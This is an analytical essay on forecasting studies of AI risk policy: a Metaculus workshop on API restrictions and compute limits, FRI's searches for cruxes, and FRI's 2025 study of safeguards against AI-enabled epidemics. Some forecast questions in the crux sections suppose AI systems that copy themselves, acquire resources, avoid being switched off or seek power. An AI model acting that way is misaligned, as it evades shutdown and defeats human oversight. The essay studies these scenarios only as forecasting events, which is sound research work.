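| Both measures 6% likely instead of 5% | 109%, which is impossible |
| 65% instead of 67% with an API restriction | 78% |
| 70% instead of 67% with an API restriction | 95% |

With five or six forecasters, shifts of this size could come from one person changing an answer, or from rounding. Medians for separate questions also need not be consistent with each other, as with the superforecasters' medians for Carlsmith's premises. Here, though, the totals nearly match. The forecasts for both measures imply an overall chance of self-improvement of 0.05 × 60% + 0.95 × 90% = 88.5%, almost the same as before. The published figures give reason to suspect that an API restriction alone would do little, but they can't establish how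 little.

### A side effect of compute limits

According to Aldred, participants were most optimistic about API restrictions and export controls as ways to reduce risk. The published forecasts do not allow a comparison with limits on compute, the computing power used to train AI. For compute limits and other hardware policies, participants forecast the number of leading developers instead of the chance of self-improvement or catastrophe.

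Participants gave a 51% chance that more than ten developers would be at the forefront of AI in 2030 if there were no compute limits, and a 68% chance if there were. They reasoned that limits would stop the richest companies from pulling ahead by using more computing power, so others would keep up. Having more developers at the forefront could intensify the race and lead them to cut corners on safety. Aldred describes the expected increase as marginal, although 17 percentage points is a third of the 51% baseline.

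The group that examined the question nonetheless agreed that compute limits would probably do more good by slowing progress than harm by intensifying the race. It published no estimate of the slowdown. Two public Metaculus forecasts imply one, though only 12 people contributed. In *US restricts compute before 2026?*, they expected AI systems capable of developing AI software by July 2028 if the United States restricted compute and by April 2027 if it did not, a delay of 15 months. The United States did not restrict compute before 2026, so Metaculus annulled the July 2028 forecast.

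The workshop's figures on leading developers are hard to reconcile. Participants gave a median of 4 developers at the forefront of transformative AI (AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution), with quartiles of 2 and 7. If those quartiles describe a probability distribution, the chance of more than seven developers is about 25%, and the chance of more than ten must be lower still. Yet participants put the chance of more than ten at 51%, even without compute limits. If the quartiles instead describe the spread of participants' best guesses, about three-quarters of them expected seven developers or fewer, which is just as hard to square with the 51% figure.

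Different definitions might explain the conflict. The median of 4 includes any developer that has done a training run with at least roughly a tenth of the compute used to produce the first transformative AI. The forecast of more than ten developers is for 2030, whether or not transformative AI exists by then, and Aldred does not say how close to the leader a developer must be. The cut-off matters because a looser one would usually include more developers. *Long list of AI questions*, a collection of possible forecasting questions, counts any lab that has done a training run with at least a hundredth of the compute of the largest run at the time.

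The field could also be crowded in 2030 and much smaller when transformative AI arrives, perhaps because training costs have driven most companies out. Or different groups of five or six people, with different views, may have answered the two questions. The 17-point difference suggests which way participants expected compute limits to work, but readers can't rely on the 51% or the 68% without knowing which explanation is right.

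### How a warning incident would change the chance of policy

Participants doubted that the US government would adopt any of the measures soon. They gave a 10% chance that it would adopt compute limits by 2025, rising to 30% if a "moderate" AI catastrophe happened first. Several explained that a warning shot could win support for proposals that had seemed politically impossible, and Aldred says this idea came up throughout the workshop.

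The group working on The Pause Perdures wrote a story about how a pause in AI development might happen. In 2026, terrorists use a language model to break into politicians' email and security cameras, then blackmail them with real and fabricated material. News coverage of the attacks creates support for a pause, and the United States leads negotiations for a treaty that bans very large training runs. China resists at first, then joins because the treaty gives it access to advanced chips.

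The threshold for a moderate catastrophe was far lower than the name suggests. A disaster, or a series of them within 30 days, counted if one head of state, cabinet member or similarly senior official from any of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council publicly expressed concern about it. Participants gave this an 80% chance by 2030. Surprisingly, they expected such a modest event to triple the chance of compute limits. They may have been imagining something much worse than the definition required, such as the blackmail campaign in the story.

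The link between incidents and policy also affects the forecasts about self-improvement. If API restrictions mostly follow accidents, as the strict rules did in the earlier example of 100 futures, their effect in a causal forecast might be larger than 23 points.

### Which forecasts came true

By October 2026, a few of the workshop's forecasts had passed their deadlines or come true early, but none of them measures the effect of a policy.

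| Forecast | Workshop median | Outcome by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US compute limits by 2025 | 10% (30% after a moderate catastrophe) | Did not happen |
| Required reporting of large training runs by 2026 | 15% | Introduced in 2023, revoked in 2025 |
| Both main candidates discuss AI meaningfully in the 2024 presidential debate | 40% | Did not happen |
| An open-source equivalent of GPT-4 by 2027 | 45% | Happened |
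| US limits on compute capacity by 2027 | 15% | Open |
| API restriction by 2027 | 7% | Open |
| API restriction and export controls by 2027 | 5% | Open |
| Three of the largest AI labs jointly commit to constrain development or deployment before 2027 | 50% | Open |
| Required firmware that tracks how chips are used by 2028 | 7% | Open |
| US–China treaty on transparency about large training runs by 2030 | 16% | Open |

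The participants' pessimism about compute limits was justified. A related Metaculus question, *Will the US place restrictions on the total compute capacity*, also resolved as No at the end of 2025. That question was slightly different. The background to its copy on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, refers to the hardware that people and companies may own and operate, whereas the workshop's forecast for 2025 was about the compute they may use in a training run.

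The participants were too pessimistic about reporting requirements, at least about whether the government would introduce them. Less than six months after Aldred's report, President Biden signed an executive order that required companies to notify the federal government about their largest training runs. The later forecasting question *Trump elected president -> AI model reporting requirements* gives the threshold as more than 10²⁶ computing operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so whether the forecast came true depends on whether "by 2026" meant that the requirement had to be introduced by then or still had to be in force.

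The participants' score depends on whether the reporting forecast counts as having come true. If it does, the four forecasts that can be judged have an average Brier score of about 0.30 (taking 10% as the forecast for compute limits), worse than the 0.25 earned by answering 50% every time. If it does not, the average is 0.12, which is much better. Four questions are too few to reveal much about the participants' skill in either case.

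The forecast of an open-source equivalent of GPT-4 came true well before its deadline. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek openly released R1, which did better than the original GPT-4 on standard tests. Its release also contradicted an assumption in the story about the pause, in which China had still not trained a model as good as GPT-4 by 2026.

Forecasts of whether various people would publicly oppose an AI race by 2025 are harder to judge, because the answers depend heavily on what counts as opposition. The median probabilities were about 25% for Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, 8.5% for the US president and 5% for China's president.

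Forecasts of whether a policy would be adopted depended heavily on the exact measure, as with export controls. Early in 2025, public forecasters gave a 75% chance in Metaculus' *Will the US enact export controls for some generative AI software* that such controls would come before 2026. This can be consistent with the workshop's low forecast, because a rule that denied software to a few foreign companies could satisfy the public question. In Metaculus' *Will the US restrict transfer of trained AI models before 2026?*, forecasters gave 89% to a rule denying transfers to some entities and only 3% to 5% to versions that denied them to everyone by default. A ban on open-sourcing is closer to a default denial, because a developer can't choose who downloads an open model. In January 2025 the US government issued export controls on the most powerful closed models, but it exempted open ones and withdrew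 the rule that May.

The term "API restriction" is just as ambiguous. On Metaculus' *Will the US restrict use of generative AI via API before 2026?*, forecasters gave a 35% chance that the government would stop some customers from using American models. The workshop's measure would instead limit what a model may do, whoever the customer is.

The workshop's broader conclusion was that meaningful US action on AI was unlikely before 2027, where "meaningful" meant reducing existential risk by more than a trivial amount. In May 2026, traders on Manifold's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order* gave only a 26% chance that the federal government would meet a weaker standard that year, by imposing at least one new safety requirement on private AI developers or deployers.

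Metaculus planned to hold another AI Pathways workshop in June 2023 and more after that, but it appears never to have published results from any of them. The EA Forum's *Metaculus* page, which lists posts about the platform, has no post from mid-2023 to spring 2024 reporting such results. A 2025 project also called *AI Pathways* invited people to forecast milestones on Metaculus, but it was a separate exercise with its own scenarios.

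## Searching for what would change forecasters' minds, 2023 to 2024

In the same spring as the Metaculus workshop, FRI was trying to find out why months of argument in the XPT had produced so little agreement about AI. It ran an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people on opposite sides of a dispute learn to state each other's case fairly and then look for evidence that would change their minds. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* in March 2024.

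The participants' main task was to find cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their forecasts of an AI catastrophe by 2100. A few of these questions were about policy.

### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

FRI picked the sceptics from people who had put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 below 1% in the XPT, explained their forecasts well and worked well with others. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. For the other group, FRI wanted people who would probably put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, suggested the first names, and FRI then searched more widely among AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew about AI. Because FRI chose people for their opinions, the gap between the groups does not show how much superforecasters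 and experts disagree in general.

An existential catastrophe meant either human extinction or a collapse, starting before 2100, that kept the world economy below $1 trillion a year or the population below one million for at least a million years.

The work took eight weeks. The sceptics read a series of essays on AI risk by Holden Karnofsky and questioned specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. All participants argued on an online forum. Every two weeks, each also had a video call with someone from the other group, in which both had to summarise the other's views. FRI paid for up to ten hours a week. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

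| AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Average at the start | 0.54% | 28.4% |
| Average at the end | 0.46% | 23.8% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |

The groups' forecasts still did not overlap when the project ended. The sceptics' median rose slightly while their average fell, so they did not move clearly in either direction. Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them, but three of the six said they did so because of how policymakers and the public had responded to GPT-4. One of them went from 60% to 30%, partly because a slowdown in AI research now seemed more likely. Another went from 21% to 18% after thinking harder about regulation, which had hardly featured in their original estimate. Other participants' all-things-considered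 forecasts may also have left out most of the effect of regulation.

### Why the two groups still disagreed

Some readers of the XPT had suspected that the superforecasters never fully understood the arguments for AI risk. To test this, FRI asked all participants at the end to give the three best arguments on each side. The concerned participants knew the sceptics' arguments that many things would have to go wrong, that killing everybody is hard, and that the case for extinction rests on theory. The sceptics described the opposing case nearly as well. Rosenberg and colleagues treat this as moderate evidence that misunderstanding and lack of engagement were not the main problem.

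A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's post about the project noticed that the concerned group's list began with the argument that humanity will survive only if many things go right, and that the sceptics' version left this out. The omission is interesting because the sceptics made the opposite argument, that extinction needs many things to go wrong. But only one concerned participant is quoted as making the survival argument, so it may not have been central to that group's thinking.

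Another possible explanation was that the groups expected different things to happen by 2030. Participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes. FRI turned 33 of them into questions for forecasts that took about ten minutes, and asked for forecasts that took about an hour on four. Participants estimated how likely each event was and how high the risk of catastrophe would be if it happened. FRI then calculated the risk if it did not happen.

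One of the best questions for narrowing the gap was whether, by the end of 2030, METR or a similar group that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities would conclude that the leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. FRI paired each sceptic with each concerned participant and looked at the median pair, whose forecasts were 22.7 percentage points apart. Once this pair knew the answer, their forecasts would be 21.5 points apart on average, so the question would close about 1.2 points, or 5%, of the gap.

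Even an excellent question could not have been much more informative to the sceptics. Someone whose forecast is 0.1% can't consistently think there is more than a 10% chance that new evidence will raise it to 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. Events before 2030 may also reveal little about the following 70 years. Several surprising events together might close more of the gap than any single answer, but FRI did not ask how people would react to such a combination.

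For each group, the most informative question that would be answered by 2030 was whether their peers would change their minds. Sceptics gave a 5% chance that the median XPT superforecaster would put AI-caused extinction at 5% or more in 2030. Their own median forecast would be 1% if this happened and 0.02% if it did not. The concerned group gave a 20% chance that at least three of five named alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems do what people intend, would halve their estimates of the risk. The group's median would be 6% if this happened and 32% if it did not, while the median sceptic's forecast would not change either way. FRI thinks people would follow their peers mainly because when someone they trust changes their mind, it suggests that important new evidence has appeared.

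The groups agreed more about the distant future. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at the mental work in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. They also gave similar chances, 30% and 40%, that within a thousand years AI would cause human extinction, a halving of the population, or very low human well-being. But the concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics' median date was 2450.

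The thousand-year question covered a longer period and a different list of harms than the original, so either change could explain why the answers were closer. The longer period probably mattered more, because when FRI kept the date at 2100 and asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period, the medians were still 1% and 32%. If the sceptics expect most of the danger after 2100, an estimate of how much a policy would lower the risk by 2100 leaves out most of what worries them.

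Rosenberg and colleagues also found that the two groups differed on more than AI. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly. The concerned group thought about what happened to other species when humans arrived, such as large mammals on most continents. They were also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps.

Commenters under FRI's post disputed that last finding. One said it describes a general worldview only if the concerned participants reason the same way about other subjects. If they do so only about AI, they may be making an exception for an idea they are attached to. Another replied that anyone who predicts a break with the past needs a theory, while a sceptic can cite the historical record. The first commenter agreed but said that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that failing to persuade people with good forecasting records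 is a strong sign that this one is wrong too. FRI has left open whether the same difference would appear in debates on other topics, so the worldview explanation is less well tested than the others.

### Questions drawn from expert interviews

The adversarial collaboration found cruxes through discussions between opponents. Researchers in a second FRI project, which ran from May 2022 to October 2023, looked for them by interviewing people individually. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes interviews of about an hour with 21 experts on AI and existential risk and 3 superforecasters. A conditional tree is a branching diagram of events that make an outcome more or less likely. The outcome here was AI-caused extinction by 2100, defined as in the XPT.

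Interviewees gave their probability of extinction, then named events that would change it substantially and that they thought at least 10% likely. They usually chose events at several dates, each a stronger sign of danger than the one before. FRI promised $1,000 to anyone whose interview produced one of the most valuable questions. Its staff then turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions with rules for deciding whether each event had happened.

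Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each of the 75 questions, and later about 20 minutes on each question in a shortlist. One of the eight lacked the official title but had a comparable record. Eleven concerned experts each answered three or six questions chosen at random from the shortlist. The average forecast of AI-caused extinction by 2100 was 0.25% among the superforecasters and 16.8% among the experts. All eight superforecasters had already taken part in the adversarial collaboration, so the second study was not an independent sample of superforecasters' views.

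### How to measure the value of information

Both studies ranked their questions by value of information, which measures how much a person expects the answer to change her forecast. Suppose she thinks an event has probability *p*. Her current forecast of extinction is *r*, and it would become *r*₁ if the event happened and *r*₀ if it did not. McCaslin and colleagues measure the distance between a new forecast *x* and the old one with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard tool in information theory:

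- distance: D(*x*, *r*) = *x* ln(*x*/*r*) + (1 − *x*) ln((1 − *x*)/(1 − *r*))
- value of information: *p* × D(*r*₁, *r*) + (1 − *p*) × D(*r*₀, *r*)

The distance is zero if the forecast stays the same and grows as the new forecast moves away from the old one in either direction. To make scores comparable, FRI divides the result by the largest value any question could have, which is the value of learning from an infallible oracle whether AI will cause extinction. That maximum is −*r* ln *r* − (1 − *r*) ln(1 − *r*).

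One of the shortlisted questions was whether, by 2030, AI systems would shut large numbers of people in some country out of voting, travel, their bank accounts, the internet, or certain jobs and housing. One superforecaster gave this a probability of 0.5% and said it would raise their forecast of extinction from 0.1% to 10%. Their score works out as follows:

1. If the event does not happen, the forecast falls to (0.1% − 0.5% × 10%) ÷ 99.5%, or about 0.05%.
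2. The distance is about 0.367 for the rise to 10% and 0.00015 for the fall to 0.05%.
3. The value of information is 0.005 × 0.367 + 0.995 × 0.00015 ≈ 0.0020.
4. The maximum for someone at 0.1% is about 0.0079, so the question earns 25% of it.

The 25% is far above the other seven superforecasters' average of about 0.5%. It raised the panel's average for the question to 3.55%, the best of any question with a 2030 date.

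McCaslin and colleagues then had the superforecasters rate ten popular AI questions from Metaculus and Manifold in the same way. Among questions to be settled by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = .025). Among questions with dates from 2050 to 2070, they were eleven times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .10).

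The finding depends a good deal on one person's answer, which scored 25%. The interview questions for 2030 averaged about 1.2% of the maximum, but without that answer the average would fall to about 0.8% and the ratio from nine to roughly six.

The comparison also favoured the interview questions. FRI chose most of the shortlist partly because the questions had done well in its first round, which included snap judgments by the same eight people. It chose the platform questions mostly because many users had answered them. McCaslin and colleagues say it is unsurprising that deliberately searching for informative questions worked better than choosing them by popularity. Their result supports asking experts for cruxes, but it gives little reason to trust the ranking of the questions, since no difference between any two was statistically significant.

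Two superforecasters on the panel also raised their forecasts of AI-caused extinction between July 2023 and the spring of 2024, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. Seven of the eight panel members completed the later survey. Their average was 0.94%, nearly four times the earlier figure, although the other five had not changed their forecasts.

### The few forecasts about policy

Only seven of the 37 questions in the adversarial collaboration concerned government policy, international cooperation or restraint in developing AI, even on a generous count. The table gives each group's median estimate of the chance that the event would happen by 2030, then its median estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 if the event does not happen and if it does.

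| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance | Concerned: risk without → with | Sceptics: chance | Sceptics: risk without → with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-month pause | 5% | 21.75% → 9% | 3% | 0.10% → 0.09% |
| AI regulation | 36% | 27.77% → 18% | 50% | 0.14% → 0.10% |
| US law requires testing of AI before deployment | 80% | 21% → 21% | 10% | 0.10% → 0.10% |
| "Muehlhauser policies", a set of measures | 65% | 22.86% → 20% | 15% | 0.10% → 0.10% |
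| Intergovernmental AI safety body | 25% | 22.22% → 17% | 15% | 0.12% → 0.10% |
| Reduction in AI investment | 12% | 25.79% → 10% | 5% | 0.11% → 0.05% |
| Developers try to shut down a power-seeking AI | 30% | 17.78% → 30% | 5% | 0.12% → 0.20% |

The intergovernmental body had to include the United States and China, have a budget above $20 million and, in the view of AI alignment organisations, understand existential risk. The shutdown question covered systems that had cost at least $10 million to develop, and it counted both voluntary shutdowns and those ordered by a regulator. The names of the pause, the regulation and the Muehlhauser policies stand for longer definitions, so the forecasts don't apply to just any pause or regulation.

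Nearly all the change in percentage points was in the concerned group's forecasts. Their median risk was about 13 points lower with a pause and about 10 points lower with regulation, while no event in the table changed the sceptics' median by as much as 0.1 points. In relative terms, the two groups were sometimes close. With regulation, the concerned group's median was 35% lower than without it, and the sceptics' was 29% lower. For the intergovernmental body, the reductions were 23% and 17%. The groups differed much more on the pause, with a reduction of 59% for the concerned group and 10% for the sceptics.

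The concerned group thought a law requiring testing was very likely and the sceptics thought it was very unlikely, but the median participant in each group said it would make no difference to the risk. The two groups could therefore argue heatedly about whether such a law would pass without discussing anything that either thought would prevent a catastrophe.

These effect sizes are rough. FRI asked participants only for the risk if the event happened, and calculated the risk if it did not happen from their overall forecasts. Comparing two medians can also mislead, as in the earlier example of the three forecasters. This happened with a question on whether AI would become a partisan issue in the United States. The concerned group's median risk was 30% if it did and 17% if it did not, but the value of information for the median member was zero.

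Forecasters also made most of their forecasts quickly. They had an hour for only one of the seven events, regulation, and the time allowed may matter. FRI asked its question about self-copying AI in both a ten-minute and an hour-long format, with slightly different wording. The sceptics' median, assuming a positive answer, was 0.25% in the ten-minute format and 1% in the longer one.

The conditional-trees study has even less on policy. One of the platform questions concerned restrictions on compute, and the superforecasters' answers gave it 0.13% of the maximum value of information, which put it 17th out of 23. McCaslin and colleagues list that score without a forecast of the risk under restrictions. Three of the interview questions come close to policy:

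| Event | Superforecasters: chance | Superforecasters: risk multiplied by | Experts: chance | Experts: risk multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 2050, AI kills over a million people and experts judge that the world's response has not reduced the danger | 6% | 23 | not asked | not asked |
| By 2050, developers try to disable an expensive AI after it seeks power | 38% | 2.4 | 54% | 1.4 |
| By 2070, spending on compute is high, experts think alignment is very difficult, and politicians pay too little attention to safety | 38% | 1.3 | 19% | 4.2 |

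These multiples compare each person's forecast if the event happens with their all-things-considered forecast, not with their forecast for a world without the event. The multiples are averages, and one superforecaster's strong opinion accounts for much of the 23. If no developer has to disable a power-seeking system by 2050, the experts' forecast of the risk falls to 0.6 times its current level. Two of the questions combine a policy failure with another alarming development, so nobody can tell how much of the change in risk comes from the policy failure. One expert suggested a future in which an AI system runs the most profitable company on the New York Stock Exchange and no regulation covers its alignment, but FRI never turned this into a finished question.

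### Why an informative question may not point to an effective policy

The concerned group's median risk forecast was 12 percentage points higher if developers tried to shut down a dangerous AI system, and the sceptics' median was two-thirds higher. An attempted shutdown would reveal that somebody had built an expensive system that seeks power, and presumably few participants believed that the shutdown itself would cause the danger.

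The published figures are even compatible with a shutdown that works well. Suppose power-seeking systems appear in 32 of 100 futures, developers try to shut them down in 30 of those, and trying cuts the risk of catastrophe from 60% to 30%. If the risk is about 16.5% in the 68 futures with no such system, the average across the 70 futures without an attempted shutdown is (2 × 60% + 68 × 16.5%) ÷ 70, or about 18%. These results match the concerned group's medians of 30% with an attempted shutdown and 17.78% without one, even though the attempt halves the risk in this example.

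FRI asked participants for the probability of catastrophe "conditional on this question resolving positively", which allowed either a conditional or a causal answer. From participants' written reasons, Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that most gave an all-things-considered forecast, which included what the event would indicate about the world in 2030. They give the example of regulation that passes because AI has developed in alarming ways. So they decline to say whether participants thought the events themselves would be good or bad. The links in McCaslin and colleagues' trees need not be causal either.

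As with the strict rules discussed earlier, the bias can also run the other way. Investment in AI might fall because the technology had proved disappointing, and such a world would be safer regardless of the fall in investment. The 13-point difference for the six-month pause may likewise include the benefit of whatever cooperation made the pause possible.

Value of information also depends on how likely an event is, so it is a poor way to judge a policy. For example, a hypothetical forecaster might put the risk at 20% without a law and 10% with it. If she thinks the law has a 1% chance of passing, it scores 0.07% of the maximum. At a 50% chance it scores 2.4%, and at 99% the score drops to 0.13%, because she already expects the law and would learn little from its passage. The law halves the risk in all three cases. A legislator deciding whether to pass it can change its chances herself, so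 she needs to know its effect on the risk rather than its score.

The six-month pause has the same problem. It was associated with one of the largest reductions in the concerned group's estimate of risk, but its median score in that group was only 0.27% of the maximum. An attempted shutdown, which was associated with a higher estimate of risk, scored 0.38%. McCaslin and colleagues regard the search for informative questions as the first step in a longer process. Later, they would ask experts and skilled forecasters which policies would reduce the risk most and what those policies would cost.

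## The 2025 study of safeguards against AI-enabled epidemics

In the searches for cruxes, a policy was one event among many, so a forecast for a world with regulation also reflected whatever had alarmed governments enough to regulate. In July 2025 FRI published *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a study that partly addressed this problem. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked participants to assume that AI had acquired a specific dangerous ability, and then to forecast the same harm with and without safeguards. This held AI's abilities constant, though worlds with and without safeguards may still differ in other ways, such as how well governments cooperate.

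### The participants and the outcome

The panel consisted of 46 experts and 22 superforecasters, who answered in the months before April 2025. Of the experts, 27 reported knowing both biosecurity and laboratory biology, about a quarter only biosecurity, and 17% only laboratory biology. More than three-quarters had a doctorate. The Forecasting Research Institute calls this the largest study so far of expert views on how language models might enable the use of biological weapons.

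The study's panel was certainly better for this subject than the XPT's, which had 12 experts on biological risk. Its members from biology labs were presumably also less likely to be already worried about existential risk, though those FRI found through workshops on AI and biosecurity may have been worried about it.

The forecasts were for a human-caused epidemic in 2028 with more than 100,000 deaths. A catastrophe in the XPT had to kill 10% of humanity, about 8,000 times as many people. Because of this difference, and because the forecasts cover a single year, they are not comparable with the XPT's percentages for 2100. A reduction in the risk of such an epidemic also should not be read as a reduction in the risk of extinction.

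### Three forecasts by the median expert

The main result is a sequence of three medians. The last column converts each into the average waiting time if every year were as dangerous as 2028.

| Assumed world | Median expert's risk in 2028 | About once in |
|---|---|---|
| No assumption about AI or safeguards | 0.3% | 330 years |
| AI has enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% | 80 years |
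| The same, with the safeguards in force | 0.4% | 250 years |

Participants also considered a milder scenario, in which AI had enabled 10% of non-experts to make the virus. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the safeguards brought the risk back close to the baseline in this scenario too.

The 0.3% baseline is an all-things-considered forecast that includes worlds in which AI has the ability, so comparing against it could understate the risk AI adds. Suppose an expert's own forecasts match the three medians, and she thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will have enabled half of non-experts by 2028. Her 0.3% is then a weighted average of 1.25% in those worlds and about 0.19% in the rest. On her view, AI would add 1.06 percentage points instead of 0.95, and the 0.4% that remains with safeguards would be about twice the risk in a world without the ability, though it is only a third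 higher than the baseline. If she gives the ability only a 2% chance, the risk without it is 0.28%, so the correction almost disappears.

Most of the experts thought AI would reach the capabilities in the study between 2030 and 2040, so the correction was probably small for them. It would be larger for anyone who expects faster progress.

### What the safeguards were

FRI grouped the safeguards into two measures, but they contain three separate requirements:

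- The most advanced AI models must be proprietary, with closed weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model or alter it.
- Those models must have protection against jailbreaking.
- Major economies must legally require companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA to screen their customers and check orders for suspicious requests.

FRI's list of key findings attributes the fall to 0.4% to measures against jailbreaking and mandatory screening. Only its fuller description adds that models would have to be proprietary. This requirement is probably the most contentious part of the package, because it would stop some developers from continuing to release the weights of their best models, whereas a company can improve its protection against jailbreaks without changing its business. The experts' forecast of 0.4% is for all three measures together,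 not for jailbreak protection and screening alone.

The 0.4% describes a world in which everything is in force at once, so it can't show how much each measure contributes. Here are three invented sets of answers that all start at 1.25% and end at 0.4%:

| Measures in force | Measures overlap | Measures work independently | Measures need each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.25% | 1.25% | 1.25% |
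| Rules on AI models only | 0.5% | 0.71% | 1.1% |
| Screening only | 0.5% | 0.71% | 1.1% |
| Both | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

If the measures overlap, a government could adopt whichever is cheaper and get nearly nine-tenths of the benefit. If each depends on the other, either one alone, such as a screening law without safeguards on AI models, would achieve less than a fifth of it. The middle column assumes that each measure cuts the risk by about 43% whether or not the other is in place, which gives 1.25% × 0.57 × 0.57 ≈ 0.4%. A fourth possibility is that one measure provides all the benefit and the other only adds cost.

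There is reason to expect some of each pattern. Closed weights and jailbreak protection plausibly depend on each other, since a person who has downloaded an open model can strip out its protections, while a closed model without protection will help anyone who knows how to phrase the request. The same reasoning applied to the Metaculus workshop's API restriction, which seemed to achieve little unless open models were also restricted. Screening can stop a person who already has the knowledge, wherever it came from, so it may make up for failures in the rules on AI.

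The scenario can be read in two ways. Participants had to assume that AI *had enabled* half of non-experts to make the virus, and then that safeguards were in place. In the first reading, the most advanced models could teach half of non-experts if developers allowed it, so safeguards on the models can remove most of that help. In the second, half of non-experts can make the virus even with those safeguards operating, and only screening can stop them. An expert who took the second reading might predict that safeguards on the models would have almost no effect, while a colleague with the same beliefs about the world who took the first predicted a large one.

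### How large the reduction is

The safeguards lower the median from 1.25% to 0.4%, a reduction of 0.85 percentage points. In relative terms there are two ways to describe it:

- as a share of the whole risk: 0.85 ÷ 1.25 = 68%
- as a share of the risk that AI added: 0.85 ÷ (1.25 − 0.3) ≈ 89%

The percentages differ because the 1.25% includes the 0.3% that the experts forecast before they assumed anything about AI. FRI's summary, that the measures come close to negating the increase, corresponds to the 89%. That figure is useful for judging whether safeguards could bring the risk back close to 0.3% if AI had this ability. The 68%, or better still the 0.85 points, is more useful for comparing the safeguards with other ways of preventing epidemics.

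The 89% also assumes that the safeguards leave the original 0.3% risk unchanged, which is unlikely to be exactly true because screening would also hinder an attacker who had never used a language model. If screening cut the risk unconnected with the new ability from 0.3% to 0.2%, AI would account for half of the remaining 0.4%. Its contribution would have fallen from 0.95 percentage points to 0.2, a cut of 79%. The total reduction is 0.85 points in either case, so that is the safest figure to quote.

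As a rough guide, a 0.85-point reduction in the annual risk of an epidemic that kills at least 100,000 people would prevent at least 850 deaths a year in expectation. The figure could be far higher, since such an epidemic might kill millions. But this estimate applies only if AI acquires the ability. Someone who gives that a 10% chance by 2028 would expect at least 85 fewer deaths a year, plus any that screening would prevent in the other 90% of cases.

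### How much weight the medians can bear

All these calculations subtract one group median from another. The result can differ from what a typical member believes, as in the earlier example of three forecasters, so the typical expert may have expected a reduction well above or below 68%.

FRI's charts for the capability scenarios show a 95% confidence interval around each median. The interval indicates how much the median might have differed if FRI had recruited other people of the same kind. With 46 answers ranked from lowest to highest, a standard calculation puts the interval at roughly the 17th to the 30th answer. For 22 superforecasters, it would run from about the 7th to the 16th. The interval therefore doesn't show how far apart the answers outside that range are, and it can be narrow even when some experts think the danger is negligible and others think it is serious.

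Overlap between the intervals for the forecasts with and without safeguards is a poor guide to whether the safeguards matter. Because the same people made both forecasts, the intervals could overlap even if every expert expected a reduction. Comparing each person's two forecasts would settle the point.

Experts disagree widely on this subject. Parry, Williams and colleagues asked a later panel a similar question about 2028 in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. In the 2025 study, the safeguards changed the median forecast by a factor of only about three. A reader's view of the total danger will therefore depend much more on which expert she believes than on whether the safeguards are in force.

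Biological attacks have been so rare that the historical record is of little use in choosing between them. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, points out that specialists using similar models have still reached vastly different conclusions about nuclear terrorism and laboratory accidents. He also cites a 2005 survey in which experts put the chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years at 50%. Much of the literature he reviews recommends combining numbers with a qualitative account of the threat, and keeping the model simple enough for others to check.

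### Why the superforecasters did not disagree

The numbers above are the experts' forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute describes the superforecasters' results on the capability scenarios as similar, and reports that both groups expected the safeguards to nearly cancel the increase in risk from AI. With probabilities this small, "similar" forecasts could still differ by a factor of two, as 0.2% and 0.4% do. Even so, the study shows no gap like the one in the XPT, where the AI experts' median for extinction was eight times the superforecasters'.

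Several differences between the studies could account for this. Participants were forecasting an epidemic in 2028, so they didn't have to imagine what AI might become by the end of the century. Epidemics are also familiar, though human-caused ones on this scale are not, whereas nobody has seen an AI system take control of anything from humanity. The biologists also had less reason to arrive with a settled view of AI risk. These explanations can't be separated because the topic, date, threshold and experts all differed between the studies.

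The agreement between superforecasters and biosecurity experts is perhaps more useful for policy than either group's exact number. In FRI's adversarial collaboration, the two sides' baselines were so far apart that a cost-benefit calculation depended on whom the reader trusted. If superforecasters and biosecurity experts roughly agree on the baseline risk, the increase from AI and the reduction from safeguards, the calculation comes out about the same with either group's figures. Both groups could still be wrong, as they were about the timing of AI progress.

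### Would the safeguards work?

Outside the study, the case for screening rests on the structure of the industry. *How to secure the DNA supply chain*, from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, calls synthetic DNA the point in the chain where intervention has the most leverage, because nearly every route to an engineered pandemic depends on it. A small number of companies in a few countries dominate the more complex end of the business. A few governments could therefore regulate most of the supply, which favours a requirement limited to major economies, like the one in FRI's scenario.

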